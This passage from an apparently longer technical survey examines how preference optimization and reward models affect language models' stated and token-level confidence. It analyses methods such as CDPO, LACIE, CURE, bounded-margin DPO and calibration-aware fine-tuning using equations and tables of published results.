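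These samples are small, and the gap does not necessarily mean that reasoning models have less information about their errors. The reasoning text has often settled on an answer before the model writes its final one, so the final answer's tokens have a probability near 1 whether or not the reasoning was sound. The uncertainty is in which chain of reasoning the model produces. Changing the temperature cannot recover that uncertainty from the answer's tokens, because their probabilities barely rank correct answers above wrong ones.

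## Preference pairs and reward models that mark down confident wrong answers

In Mistral-7B, a probe could still distinguish confident right answers from confident wrong ones after ten rounds of preference optimization. Further training might get the model to use that information in its replies. One approach keeps preference optimization but adds preference pairs that differ in confidence, or corrects reward models that score confident wording too highly. These methods act on the confidence a model states in numbers or words, not directly on its token probabilities. Most of the experiments used models of 4 to 9 billion parameters.

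### What a pair contrasts

Suppose a response consists of an answer $a$ followed by a statement of confidence $c$. Its log-probability is a sum of two terms:

$$\ln \pi(a,c\mid x) = \ln \pi(a\mid x) + \ln \pi(c\mid x,a)$$

DPO works on the difference between the log-probabilities of two responses, so any term they share cancels. If both responses give the same answer with different stated confidence, only the confidence term remains, and training changes the confidence the model states without directly changing how likely it is to give that answer. If they give different answers and state no confidence, only the answer term remains. Training then makes the right answer more likely relative to the wrong one, but the pair contains no comparison of confidence with accuracy.

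Training on pairs of right and wrong answers can make a model's confidence less reliable. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on the same data with SFT and with DPO, and found that SFT produced well-calibrated confidence while DPO made calibration worse. For multiple-choice tasks, the rejected response was a random wrong option. For TriviaQA and the mathematics set GSM8K, it was an empty reply, so those pairs taught the model that answering is better than not answering.

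*Forward versus Backward* (2026) trained models on correct and incorrect chains of reasoning and then had them check their own work. The original model flagged 67.8% of its errors, while the two trained versions flagged 44.7% and 46.3% of theirs. The trained models were also more accurate, so part of the drop may be because their remaining errors were harder to spot.

### One question, four replies

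The earlier question about the capital of Saskatchewan could get four replies, which name either Regina or Saskatoon and express either confidence or doubt. A reward model has to rank all four, and the ranking determines what the language model learns about confidence.

| Ranking (1 is best) | Regina, confident | Regina, doubtful | Saskatoon, doubtful | Saskatoon, confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
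| Rewards calibration | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Rewards doubt everywhere | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Rewards confidence everywhere | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Rewards content only | 1= | 1= | 3= | 3= |

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) proposes the first ranking as the standard for a reward model that is capable at the task. Both rankings put the confident error last, so a test that used only wrong answers could not distinguish them.

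The difference appears when the model is unsure. Let $p$ be the probability that its answer is right, $g_R$ the reward that confidence adds to a right answer, and $g_W$ the reward that doubt adds to a wrong one. Confidence earns more on average when

$$p\,g_R > (1-p)\,g_W, \qquad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{g_W}{g_R+g_W} \quad (\text{for } g_R, g_W > 0)$$

In the first ranking, both gains are positive, so the model does best by stating confidence above some threshold and doubt below it. Equal gains put the threshold at 50%. If the gain from doubt on a wrong answer, $g_W$, is three times the gain from confidence on a right one, $g_R$, the threshold is 75%. In the second ranking, $g_R$ is negative, so doubt earns more reward than confidence even when the model is certain. In the third, $g_W$ is negative, so confidence always earns more reward.

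Pairs that hold the answer fixed produce a similar threshold under DPO. Suppose the training data prefer high confidence on right answers and low confidence on wrong ones, and the model cannot tell apart a group of answers of which a share $p$ is right. The loss is then lowest when

$$\frac{\pi(\text{high})}{\pi(\text{low})} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{high})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{low})}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

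At the optimum with $\beta = 0.1$, training multiplies the odds of stating high confidence by about 58 when 60% of the answers are right, and divides them by about 58 when 40% are right. Real training stops well short of this optimum, but pairs with only two levels of confidence still teach the model to sort its answers into probably right and probably wrong, not to state 60% confidence when 60% are right. Such pairs could therefore improve discrimination considerably and still leave the model's stated confidence badly calibrated.

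### The preference for confidence in reward models

*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) gave early evidence of how reward models score expressions of doubt. It scored short openings of answers with an open reward model trained on human preferences. Plain statements averaged 4.03, emphatic ones such as "I'm certain" 0.82, and hedged ones −1.86. The human preference data behind that model showed a similar but much weaker pattern. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones, and emphatic expressions were also slightly more common in rejected texts. The raters seem to have disliked doubt more than they liked displays of certainty.

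In an experiment with 25 participants, people relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as they relied on emphatic ones. When an answer was hedged, they looked it up themselves about 90% of the time. A model that stops hedging will therefore sound confident to readers, even if it adds no emphatic language.

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested how reward models respond to numerical confidence scores. They used RewardBench, which pairs a better (chosen) and a worse (rejected) response to each prompt, and appended random scores from 7 to 10 for high confidence or from 0 to 3 for low. When two copies of a response differed only in their score, the reward models consistently favoured the copy with the high score, whether the response was originally chosen or rejected. When chosen responses had low scores and rejected ones had high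 scores, the models picked many more of the rejected responses than before.

A control experiment links this bias to the behaviour of trained models. Leng and colleagues ran RLHF on Llama3-8B with PPO (proximal policy optimization). They asked for a confidence score in a quarter of the single-turn prompts but left the reward model uncorrected. When the model answered without written reasoning, the AUROC of its stated confidence was between 0.50 and 0.52 on all six test sets. After ordinary PPO without those prompts, the AUROC was as high as 0.65 on one test set.

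Newer reward models still have the bias. Fein and colleagues tested five, including the one then leading RewardBench 2, by adding a short hedge to an answer. With the hedge, the models preferred a right answer to a wrong one less often, by 9 to 31 percentage points (22.6 on average).

### PPO-M, PPO-C and CDPO

Leng and colleagues proposed three corrections. PPO-M fine-tunes an existing reward model $R$ on four versions of each preference pair, before PPO begins. With $y_c$ and $y_r$ for the chosen and rejected responses, and $h$ and $l$ for high and low confidence scores, the loss is the average of

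$$-\ln\sigma\big(R(y_c,h)-R(y_c,l)\big)-\ln\sigma\big(R(y_r,l)-R(y_r,h)\big)$$

Both comparisons use the same response and change only the score. The method doesn't require correct answers because it treats the chosen response as correct. This makes the data easy to collect, but people may choose a response for its tone or detail rather than its accuracy.

PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and changes how PPO uses it. It removes the confidence score from the response, obtains a reward $\hat r$ for the rest, and compares this with a running average $\bar r$ of earlier rewards. With stated confidence $s$ on a scale from 0 to 1, the final reward is

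$$r = \hat r + 2\,(\hat r-\bar r)(s-0.5)$$

A response that scores 1 point above the average gains 0.8 if it states 90% confidence and loses 0.8 if it states 10%. For a response 1 point below the average, the signs reverse. Because the adjustment is linear in the stated confidence $s$, the best strategy is always to state 100% or 0%, depending on which side of the average the response is likely to fall.

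CDPO (calibrated DPO) adds the two comparisons from PPO-M to the DPO loss. With $r(y)$ as defined for DPO earlier, and $\delta(u,v)=\ln\sigma(\beta[r(u)-r(v)])$, it minimises the average of

$$-\,\delta(y_c,y_r)-w\,\big[\delta(y_ch,\,y_cl)+\delta(y_rl,\,y_rh)\big]$$

The first term compares content, the other two compare confidence, and $w$ sets their weight.

The study measured ECE, AUROC and accuracy on six datasets, including science, common-sense and mathematics questions. The table gives unweighted averages of the published results for answers without written reasoning.

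| Model and training | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, PPO | 0.41 | 0.55 | 54.1% |
| Llama3-8B, PPO-M | 0.37 | 0.56 | 54.4% |
| Llama3-8B, PPO-C | 0.33 | 0.54 | 53.6% |
| Mistral-7B, PPO | 0.40 | 0.54 | 55.7% |
| Mistral-7B, PPO-M | 0.33 | 0.52 | 55.7% |
| Mistral-7B, DPO | 0.40 | 0.55 | 55.7% |
| Mistral-7B, DPO with extra content pairs | 0.32 | 0.54 | 56.4% |
| Mistral-7B, CDPO | 0.26 | 0.61 | 56.4% |

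PPO-M and PPO-C reduced calibration error with almost no loss of accuracy, but stated confidence became no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Mistral-7B's result with PPO-M on SciQ's science questions looks very much like successor A, the model that always states its average accuracy. ECE fell from 0.097 to 0.011, while AUROC fell from 0.55 to 0.51. The model was right 88.8% of the time, so stating 9 out of 10 for every answer would have given an ECE of 0.012 and an AUROC of 0.50.

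Lowering confidence across the board also fails on hard questions. Without written reasoning, Llama3-8B solved only 12% of the GSM8K problems after PPO-M, and its ECE on them was still 0.84. If it was overconfident throughout, its average stated confidence must have been about 96%.

CDPO did better on discrimination. In the control, shown one row above it in the table, further DPO on the same responses without the confidence comparisons produced more than half of the drop in ECE but did not raise AUROC. The gain in AUROC from 0.54 to 0.61 therefore came from the pairs that varied confidence. On SciQ, CDPO raised AUROC from 0.58 to 0.72, while ECE rose slightly, from 0.085 to 0.097. This pattern is expected from pairs that teach a model to sort its answers by confidence rather than to give exact confidence values.

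It is unclear why PPO-M did not have the same effect, since it used the same kind of comparisons. One possible reason is that PPO-M depends on the reward model to detect errors in new answers. CDPO trains the language model itself, which may contain better information about whether its answers are correct.

None of the three methods trained models to abstain, so accuracy fairly measures how many questions the models answered correctly. Leng and colleagues did not report how many of those correct answers would pass a confidence threshold. Later work has moved away from this design. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) groups it with other methods that sample confidence as text and train it through a single reward. The paper argues that sampling blocks a direct gradient from the calibration error, and that a better reward formula cannot fix this.

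### Removing the bias with a probe

Fein and colleagues corrected reward models without retraining them. They gave a reward model the same answers with and without a hedge and recorded its last layer's activity, a vector $\mathbf h$, for each. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, is a direction $\mathbf p$ that represents hedging. They then subtracted each response's component along that direction:

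$$\mathbf h' = \mathbf h - \alpha\,(\mathbf p^{\top}\mathbf h)\,\mathbf p$$

Setting $\alpha = 1$ removes the whole component. If the reward is a linear function of $\mathbf h$, as it is in most reward models, hedged and direct versions then receive exactly the same average reward on the examples used to find $\mathbf p$. The correction removes the average penalty for doubt from both right and wrong answers, so any remaining preference must come from other information in $\mathbf h$.

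The published results show how often each reward model preferred the hedged version of an answer to the direct one, before and after the correction. For right answers, the results are split by whether the reward model had ranked the right answer first when no answer contained a hedge.

| Reward model | Wrong answers | Right answers, ranked correctly | Right answers, ranked wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
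| Skywork-Llama-8B | 5% → 60% | 2% → 35% | 6% → 61% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 13% → 64% | 3% → 32% | 9% → 52% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 5% → 60% | 1% → 37% | 9% → 61% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 26% → 70% | 5% → 28% | 26% → 67% |
| DeBERTa | 34% → 46% | 30% → 41% | 46% → 60% |

*Unweighted averages over four question sets.*

After the correction, the reward models preferred the hedged version of a right answer in 28% to 41% of cases, even when they had ranked that answer correctly. The shift towards hedging was larger for wrong answers and for right answers that the reward model had ranked incorrectly. The corrected preference therefore depends on how well the reward model can tell right answers from wrong ones. This is better than a general preference for hedging, though it may be little help when the language model can correctly answer questions that the reward model misjudges.

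In a second test, Fein and colleagues appended "low", "medium" or "high" confidence labels to answers instead of hedges, and measured how well the reward model's preferred label correlated with correctness. Removing the corresponding directions raised the rank correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B, apparently because those directions also carried useful information. Removing only half of the component in Skywork-Llama-8B left the correlation at 0.35. The right strength therefore differs between reward models, and a developer needs answers labelled for correctness to find it.

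The reward models' average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1% after the hedging correction, so the correction did not harm their general performance. Fein and colleagues did not train a language model with the corrected rewards, so it is unknown whether such a model would discriminate better or how many right answers it would lose.

### Pairs chosen by a listener

People also infer confidence from tone and detail, which a numerical score does not capture. *LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) built preference pairs from the effect of replies on a listener. A speaker model wrote ten replies to each of 10,000 TriviaQA questions. A second model, the listener, saw each reply with the answer blanked out and judged from the wording whether to accept it. The researchers ranked the replies using the listener's decisions and the correct answers.

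Right answers that the listener accepted and wrong answers that it rejected shared the top rank. Right answers that it rejected came next, and wrong answers that it accepted came last. This ranking produces five types of preference pairs, and the training data contained 2,757 of each.

| Preferred reply | Dispreferred reply | What the pair favours |
|---|---|---|
| Right, convincing | Right, unconvincing | Confidence on a right answer |
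| Wrong, unconvincing | Wrong, convincing | Doubt on a wrong answer |
| Right, convincing | Wrong, convincing | The right answer |
| Right, unconvincing | Wrong, convincing | The right answer, and doubt |
| Wrong, unconvincing | Right, unconvincing | The wrong answer |

In three of the five types, the replies differ in how convincing they are, and the less convincing reply wins in two of those three, so the data favour doubt overall. The last type is odd because it trains the model to prefer "Saskatoon, but I'm not sure" to "Regina, but I'm not sure", while Fein and colleagues' standard ranks the Regina reply higher.

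After DPO on these pairs, the listener's acceptance predicted correctness better. In the Mistral-7B base model, its AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.74 and its ECE fell from 0.15 to 0.12. In Llama3-70B, AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.80. A control trained only to prefer right answers to wrong ones reached an AUROC of 0.58 in Mistral-7B and 0.65 in Llama3-70B, so most of the gain came from taking the listener into account. Abstentions may also have contributed to the AUROC gain, because Stengel-Eskin and colleagues excluded them from ECE but mention no such exclusion for AUROC.

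The models also declined more questions after this training, although the training data contained no examples of declining. The two Llama3 base models declined about 13% of questions beforehand. The table shows the effect on the three base models.

| Base model | Abstentions after LACIE | Right answers, share of all questions | Original model's accuracy on questions LACIE declined | On questions LACIE answered |
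|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 25% | 55% → 45% | 33% | 62% |
| Llama3-8B | 35% | 49% → 39% | 36% | 56% |
| Llama3-70B | 33% | 58% → 46% | 47% | 64% |

The abstentions were selective, since the original models did much worse on the declined questions. But each model also gave about a fifth fewer right answers, and accuracy on answered questions rose by only 1 to 5 percentage points. The published starting point for Mistral-7B is uncertain, because its reported abstention rate is 0.8%, while its accuracies of 55% on all questions and 59% on answered ones imply that it declined about 7%.

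The drop in right answers was smaller in Llama3 models that had already gone through chat training. In the 70-billion-parameter version, right answers fell from 74% to 73% of all questions, while abstentions rose from 2% to 5% and AUROC rose from 0.61 to 0.70.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues then replaced the listener with people. Five annotators accepted or rejected Mistral-7B's answers to trivia questions, and the analysis excluded questions whose answers the annotators already knew. They accepted 31 right answers from the original model and 30 from the trained one. They also accepted 32 of the original model's 42 wrong answers, compared with 17 of the trained model's 41. This drop is statistically significant, but it comes from one small model and fewer than 80 questions per version. Some of it came from the trained model abstaining rather than hedging better.

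A later experiment shows how much such gains depend on where the hedges go. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) added hedges to every wrong turn in a collaborative task and to no others. People's acceptance of the wrong turns fell from 59% to 34%, and their acceptance of correct turns did not change significantly. When the hedges were instead based on a measure of the system's own uncertainty, acceptance of the errors left unhedged rose from 56% to 62%. Readers may take the absence of a hedge as a sign that a statement is reliable, so a model that hedges in the wrong places could make some of its errors more convincing.

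### Correcting confidence claim by claim

A long reply may contain twenty claims, some solid and some guessed, and one confidence score for the whole reply cannot separate them. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to break its answer into short claims and give each a confidence between 0 and 1. Their method, CURE, first uses SFT and reinforcement learning to teach the format. It then builds preference pairs in three steps:

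1. The model writes its reasoning and a list of claims with confidence scores.
2. An automatic fact-checker compares each claim with search results.
3. A larger model rewrites the confidence scores, and the reasoning about them, but keeps the claims. It aims for more than 0.8 on supported claims, about 0.5 on unclear ones and nearly 0 on unsupported ones.

The corrected version becomes the preferred response, and the original becomes the rejected one. After DPO on these pairs, a final round of reinforcement learning rewards correct claims. This round leaves out the confidence tokens so that the model cannot use them to raise its reward.

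Liu and Wang measured each stage separately. The table gives their results on FactBench, a test of long factual replies. The last column, calculated from the accuracies, is the Brier score a model would get if it gave every claim the same confidence, equal to its average accuracy.

| Stage | Accuracy of claims | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Brier score of constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
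| Before confidence training | 78.1% | 0.157 | 0.200 | 0.605 | 0.171 |
| After DPO on corrected pairs | 82.5% | 0.159 | 0.214 | 0.648 | 0.144 |
| After the final round | 84.4% | 0.136 | 0.195 | 0.667 | 0.132 |

DPO improved discrimination, but ECE did not fall and the Brier score got worse. At every stage, giving every claim the same confidence would have produced a better Brier score than the model's confidence scores did. The extreme target scores may be partly responsible. The model can learn from them whether to raise or lower its confidence, but a claim that is right 70% of the time gets a target near 0 or 1 far more often than one near 0.7.

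The same step improved every measure on a harder test, writing biographies. ECE fell from 0.438 to 0.195, the Brier score fell from 0.446 to 0.266, and AUROC rose from 0.618 to 0.688. The model had been badly overconfident on this test, where only 49% of its claims were correct, so lowering its confidence on wrong claims also brought its overall confidence much closer to its accuracy.

Accuracy rose as well, although the two responses in each pair contained the same claims. This may be because the model reasons about its confidence before it lists the claims, so the claims follow different words in the two responses and their probabilities do not cancel in the DPO loss. Accuracy could also rise because a model makes fewer and safer claims. Liu and Wang checked for this by measuring recall, the share of relevant facts that a reply includes, and found the full method competitive with the original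 model. They did not report recall for the DPO step alone.

In *LoVeC*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used finer targets: scores from 0 to 10 that the model adds after every sentence. Both responses in a preference pair contain the same sentences, but the preferred one has a fact-checker's ratings and the rejected one has random other scores. A sentence rated 7 may have a rejected score of 2 in one pair and 9 in another, so the model learns to give a particular score rather than just to raise or lower its scores.

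On fixed texts about entities from real chatbot conversations, Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached a Brier score of 0.060 after this training, compared with 0.091 after SFT on the preferred responses alone. Its calibration error fell from 0.152 to 0.050, and the rank correlation between confidence and factual accuracy rose from 0.51 to 0.60. The improvements also appeared on two question sets that the training had not covered. The length and factual accuracy of the model's own text stayed about the same, so the better scores did not come from writing less or avoiding difficult facts.

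The two studies differ on whether confidence training needs preference pairs. In CURE, replacing the DPO step with GRPO and a reward based on the Brier score gave a lower ECE (0.136 against 0.159) but an AUROC of only 0.602. Liu and Wang explain that GRPO compares whole responses with different claims, so differences in content mask differences in calibration. Zhang and colleagues found GRPO and DPO about equally good, even when the model wrote its own text. They used a logarithmic reward and graded ratings, so the result in CURE may reflect its reward and labels more than a general limit of GRPO.

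## Limiting how far preference optimization raises confidence

CDPO and related methods add preference pairs that differ in stated confidence. Other methods keep ordinary preference pairs and either limit how strongly those pairs change the model or correct its confidence afterwards. These other methods act mostly on token-level confidence, and researchers have tested them on models of 1.3 to 8 billion parameters.

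### Why DPO keeps widening the gap

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced DPO. Its loss depends only on the gap $\Delta$ between the preferred response $y_w$ and the rejected response $y_l$:

$$L=-\ln\sigma(\beta\Delta),\qquad \Delta=r(y_w)-r(y_l)$$

As before, $r(y)$ is the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of a response. The gap starts at zero, because the model and its frozen copy are identical at first. At a gap of $\Delta$, training has multiplied the odds of the preferred response against the rejected one by $e^{\Delta}$. The derivative of the loss shows how strongly training pushes the gap wider:

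$$\frac{dL}{d\Delta}=-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)=-\frac{\beta}{1+e^{\beta\Delta}}$$

This is negative at every finite gap, so widening the gap always lowers the loss. With $\beta = 0.1$, the numbers are:

| Gap $\Delta$ | Odds multiplied by | Loss | Size of the push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.693 | 0.050 |
| 10 | 22,000 | 0.313 | 0.027 |
| 20 | 490 million | 0.127 | 0.012 |
| 50 | 5 × 10²¹ | 0.0067 | 0.00067 |
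| 100 | 3 × 10⁴³ | 0.000045 | 0.0000045 |

The push is still more than half its original size when the odds have grown 22,000-fold. It keeps shrinking after that but never reaches zero. The shrinking helps by concentrating training on pairs the model still ranks wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without it could make the model degenerate.

The push also affects the two responses differently. Huang and colleagues derived its effect on each token's logit, which is proportional to one minus the token's probability in both responses. In the preferred response, the upward push shrinks as the token becomes certain, as in SFT. In the rejected response, the downward push grows as the token becomes less likely. DPO can therefore keep widening the gap between the responses by making the rejected one less likely, even when it has stopped making the preferred one more likely.

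### Why a wide gap need not mean high confidence

Huang and colleagues go further, presenting a theorem that DPO drives the probability of the model's leading token towards 1 on questions whose answers the reference model doesn't know. The DPO loss does keep pushing the preferred response up relative to the rejected one without limit, but it doesn't follow that the leading token's probability approaches 1, because the two responses being compared need not be the model's two most likely ones.

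Suppose a model gives "Regina" and "Saskatoon" a probability of 0.02 each, and training lowers them to 0.01 and 0.0001. The gap between their log-probabilities has grown by $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$, as the loss requires, but the preferred answer is now half as likely. Nearly 99% of the probability lies on other answers, and the gap does not depend on how that probability is spread among them.

*DPO-Shift* (2025) found that the likelihoods of both the preferred and the rejected responses fell sharply during DPO, on both training and test data. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) produced the same effect with a single prompt and one-token responses. When the preferred and rejected tokens were similar in meaning, the tokens whose likelihood rose most were often opposite in meaning to the preferred one.

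The gap also depends on the length of the replies. Two replies of 100 tokens reach a gap of 20 if training moves the probability of a typical token from 0.50 to 0.55 in the preferred reply and from 0.50 to 0.45 in the rejected one, so a gap this large can arise without any single token becoming nearly certain.

Finally, Huang and colleagues used preference pairs from UltraFeedback, a collection in which several language models answer the same prompt and GPT-4 picks the better reply. These pairs had almost no overlap with the factual questions used for testing, so DPO changes confidence on those questions only through whatever generalises from the training pairs. The derivation explains why long training keeps changing a model, but only measurements can show whether such training creates confident errors.

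### Capping the gap

The remedy that Huang and colleagues propose is to stop rewarding the gap beyond a certain size. Their bounded-margin DPO minimises the average of

$$-\ln\sigma\big(\min(\beta\Delta,\,M)\big),\qquad M=M_0\exp\!\Big(-\gamma\,\frac{H_{\text{ref}}}{\ln|V|}\Big)$$

Here $H_{\text{ref}}$ is the entropy of the reference model's first token, and $|V|$ is the number of tokens in its vocabulary. Once $\beta\Delta$ exceeds the cap $M$, the pair's gradient is exactly zero. The cap is lower where the reference model is less certain.

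With the main settings ($M_0=3.8$, $\gamma=1$), the cap for Mistral-7B ranges from 3.8 at zero entropy to 1.4 at maximum entropy. It is about 3.5 at an entropy of 0.9, the starting model's average on the test questions. By the time training reaches this cap, the push has fallen to 6% of its original size, so the cap removes only a weak remainder. That remainder may still matter in long training, because Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, scales its steps relative to the recent size of the gradients.

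The main experiment trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on 3,000 pairs for ten epochs (passes through the data). The table shows results on the same 22,267 questions as before, with a cut-off of 0.95 for confident errors.

| Epoch | Confident errors, standard → bounded | Accuracy, standard → bounded | ECE, standard → bounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,630 → 1,591 | 47.6% → 47.6% | 0.282 → 0.279 |
| 3 | 1,890 → 1,612 | 46.8% → 47.5% | 0.324 → 0.291 |
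| 5 | 2,045 → 1,610 | 45.8% → 47.5% | 0.354 → 0.298 |
| 8 | 2,409 → 1,559 | 43.8% → 47.6% | 0.391 → 0.332 |
| 10 | 2,137 → 1,480 | 42.9% → 47.6% | 0.410 → 0.363 |

Bounded DPO made 35% fewer confident errors than standard DPO at epoch 8, but only 2.4% fewer after one epoch. The 35% reduction is measured against a standard DPO model that long training had damaged, as its falling accuracy shows. The starting model, which was already instruction-tuned, made 1,615 confident errors. Bounded DPO made 3% fewer than that at epoch 8 and 8% fewer at epoch 10. Stopping standard DPO after one epoch would have avoided most of the damage without any cap.

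Bounded DPO did not improve calibration, even though it led to fewer confident errors. In the table, its ECE rises from 0.279 after one epoch to 0.363 after ten. The 0.279 is doubtful, because two other tables in the paper list one-epoch runs with the same error counts but ECEs of 0.377 for standard DPO and 0.362 for bounded DPO. If the 0.362 is correct, bounded DPO's ECE stayed flat, which fits better with the small change in the gap between the top two tokens' logits. In either case, the model's final ECE was no better than the 0.357 it started with.

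This is possible because confident errors made up only about 13% of the model's wrong answers at epoch 10. A wrong answer whose confidence falls from 0.96 to 0.94 also no longer counts as a confident error, but it contributes nearly as much to ECE as before.

A simpler change, doubling $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.2, worked about as well as bounded DPO in short training. The larger $\beta$ keeps the trained model closer to the reference model. After one epoch, standard DPO with this setting made 1,595 confident errors, against 1,591 for bounded DPO with $\beta = 0.1$, and its ECE was slightly higher (0.370 against 0.362). Huang and colleagues did not report results for the larger $\beta$ over ten epochs, where the cap had its main effect.

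There is little evidence that lowering the cap for uncertain prompts helps. In a pilot with 2,000 questions, the model made 140 confident errors before DPO and 153 after one epoch of standard DPO. With a fixed cap it made 142, and with nine versions of an entropy-dependent cap it made between 138 and 143. The differences between the fixed and entropy-dependent caps are too small to show a benefit.

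Results on other models varied. Starting from Tülu 3's SFT checkpoint, two epochs of standard DPO produced 132 confident errors and bounded DPO produced 94. Bounded DPO did not help Qwen3-8B, apparently because standard DPO had not made that model's leading token much more dominant.

The evidence on discrimination is encouraging but hard to interpret. Among answers with confidence of at least 0.95, the AUROC of token-level confidence was 0.61 for the reference model, 0.56 after standard DPO and 0.71 after bounded DPO. A cap can prevent preference training from making confidence less informative, but it is unclear why it should make confidence more informative than in the reference model. The paper does not specify how long the models in this comparison were trained, and it reports no AUROC over all answers.

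Bounded DPO kept accuracy close to the starting 47.8% throughout. After one epoch, the model gave 9,012 confident right answers, compared with 8,973 under standard DPO. The paper does not report these counts for later epochs. On present evidence, capping the gap protects a model from excessive preference training but does not repair overconfidence caused by earlier training.

### Preference collapse

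DPO's gap grows without limit only if the data always favour the same response. When raters disagree, the loss has a minimum at a finite gap, but that gap can still be far wider than the disagreement justifies. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) call the extreme form of this effect *preference collapse*, where the model almost entirely ignores minority preferences.

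RLHF usually assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the difference between two rewards determines how often people prefer one response. If 70% prefer response 1, the difference is $\ln(0.7/0.3)\approx 0.85$. Rafailov and colleagues show that RLHF and DPO share the same best policy:

$$\pi(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the reward. With $\beta=0.1$, this policy multiplies the odds of response 1 by $e^{8.5}$, or about 4,800. If the reference model gave the two responses equal probability, the trained model chooses response 1 over response 2 in 99.98% of cases. It would match the raters' 70% only if $\beta$ were 1. With no penalty at all for leaving the reference model, even a majority of 51% would lead to a choice of 100% to 0%.

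One remedy replaces the penalty for diverging from the reference model with a bonus for spreading probability over responses. The objective becomes the average of $r(x,y)-\ln\pi(y\mid x)$, and its best policy is proportional to $e^{r(x,y)}$, which reproduces the reward model's 70% preference exactly. In practice, Xiao, Li and colleagues reduced the divergence between the model's choices and the reward model's preferences by 29% in Llama-2-7B and 41% in OPT-1.3B.

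This corrects the model's estimate of what people prefer, but people can prefer a false answer. If 70% of raters preferred the wrong answer "Saskatoon", a model that matched them would give it 70% confidence.

### Calibration-aware fine-tuning

Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, argue that preference collapse carries over to multiple-choice questions. In their account, a model that has learned to concentrate probability on one of two responses also concentrates it on one of four options, whether or not that option is correct. They did not test this link directly, but it is consistent with Moon's finding that preference optimization raised confidence in the chosen option while accuracy hardly changed.

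Their remedy starts from the finished model, since developers often have no access to earlier checkpoints. Calibration-aware fine-tuning (CFT) trains it on 3,000 multiple-choice questions from three datasets, using the loss

$$-\ln\pi(y\mid x)$$

where $y$ is the letter of the correct option. Despite its name, the reported version of CFT contains no calibration term. It is ordinary SFT on labelled answers, and adding an explicit penalty for miscalibration gave similar results.

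The loss can restore calibration because it is a proper scoring rule, like the pre-training loss. SFT on example conversations uses the same formula but mostly teaches wording, and Zhu and colleagues found that it usually worsened calibration. They also found that LoRA protected calibration, so part of CFT's success may come from its use of a memory-saving form of LoRA.

The table compares CFT with temperature scaling on new questions from the three training datasets and on ARC-Challenge, a science test that the training did not cover.

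| Model | ECE on training datasets: before / rescaled / CFT | ECE on ARC: before / rescaled / CFT | Accuracy on training datasets, before → CFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.195 / 0.113 / 0.024 | 0.121 / 0.068 / 0.069 | 62.3% → 64.1% |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.142 / 0.060 / 0.038 | 0.085 / 0.022 / 0.033 | 43.4% → 44.8% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.156 / 0.067 / 0.054 | 0.133 / 0.116 / 0.023 | 62.1% → 66.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201 / 0.080 / 0.065 | 0.132 / 0.099 / 0.042 | 63.3% → 65.1% |

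CFT improved calibration in every model without reducing accuracy, and much of the improvement carried over to ARC. Its advantage over temperature scaling is less consistent. Temperature scaling did as well or better on ARC for two of the four models. On the training datasets, it did better for all four models by a measure that covers the probabilities of all the options, not only the chosen one.

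Xiao, Hou and colleagues do not report AUROC, so it is unknown whether CFT improved discrimination. The trained models kept most of their general ability as assistants. In comparisons judged by GPT-4, the CFT version won more often than the original for Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 and slightly less often for Vicuna and Mistral.

The paper also defines a theoretical threshold, the highest accuracy that a model can reach with an ECE of zero. Below this threshold (the *calibratable regime*), training can remove all calibration error without lowering accuracy, but above it (the *non-calibratable regime*), some error has to remain. According to the paper, models usually lie below the threshold just after preference optimization, and further training for accuracy can push them above it.

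To illustrate the second regime, the researchers also trained the models to predict the text of the questions. Accuracy on the training datasets rose by 17 to 23 percentage points, but ECE was higher than after CFT, at 0.05 to 0.10. This version, regularised CFT, needed an explicit calibration penalty, which works in repeated steps:

1. Sort the training questions into bins by the model's highest option probability.
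2. Measure the accuracy in each bin.
3. Set a target for each question that gives the top option its bin's accuracy and divides the rest among the other options.
4. Train on the usual loss plus the squared difference between the model's probabilities and these targets.

Both parts of the loss are necessary. Without the penalty, one model reached 90% accuracy but was poorly calibrated. With the penalty alone, its ECE was close to zero but its accuracy was only 25%, the same as random guessing among four options.

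The theory is less convincing than the experiments. Nobody knows how to calculate the threshold for a given model, and high accuracy does not rule out a low ECE. A model that is right 85% of the time could give its chosen option a probability of 0.85 on every question, like successor A in the earlier example, and have an ECE of zero without changing any answers. The two regimes are better understood as describing what fine-tuning tends to do. When it fits the training questions too closely, confidence rises faster than accuracy on new ones. The large gain in accuracy is consistent with this reading, since on ARC this version did no better than plain CFT.

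### SFT, GRPO and DPO on the same data

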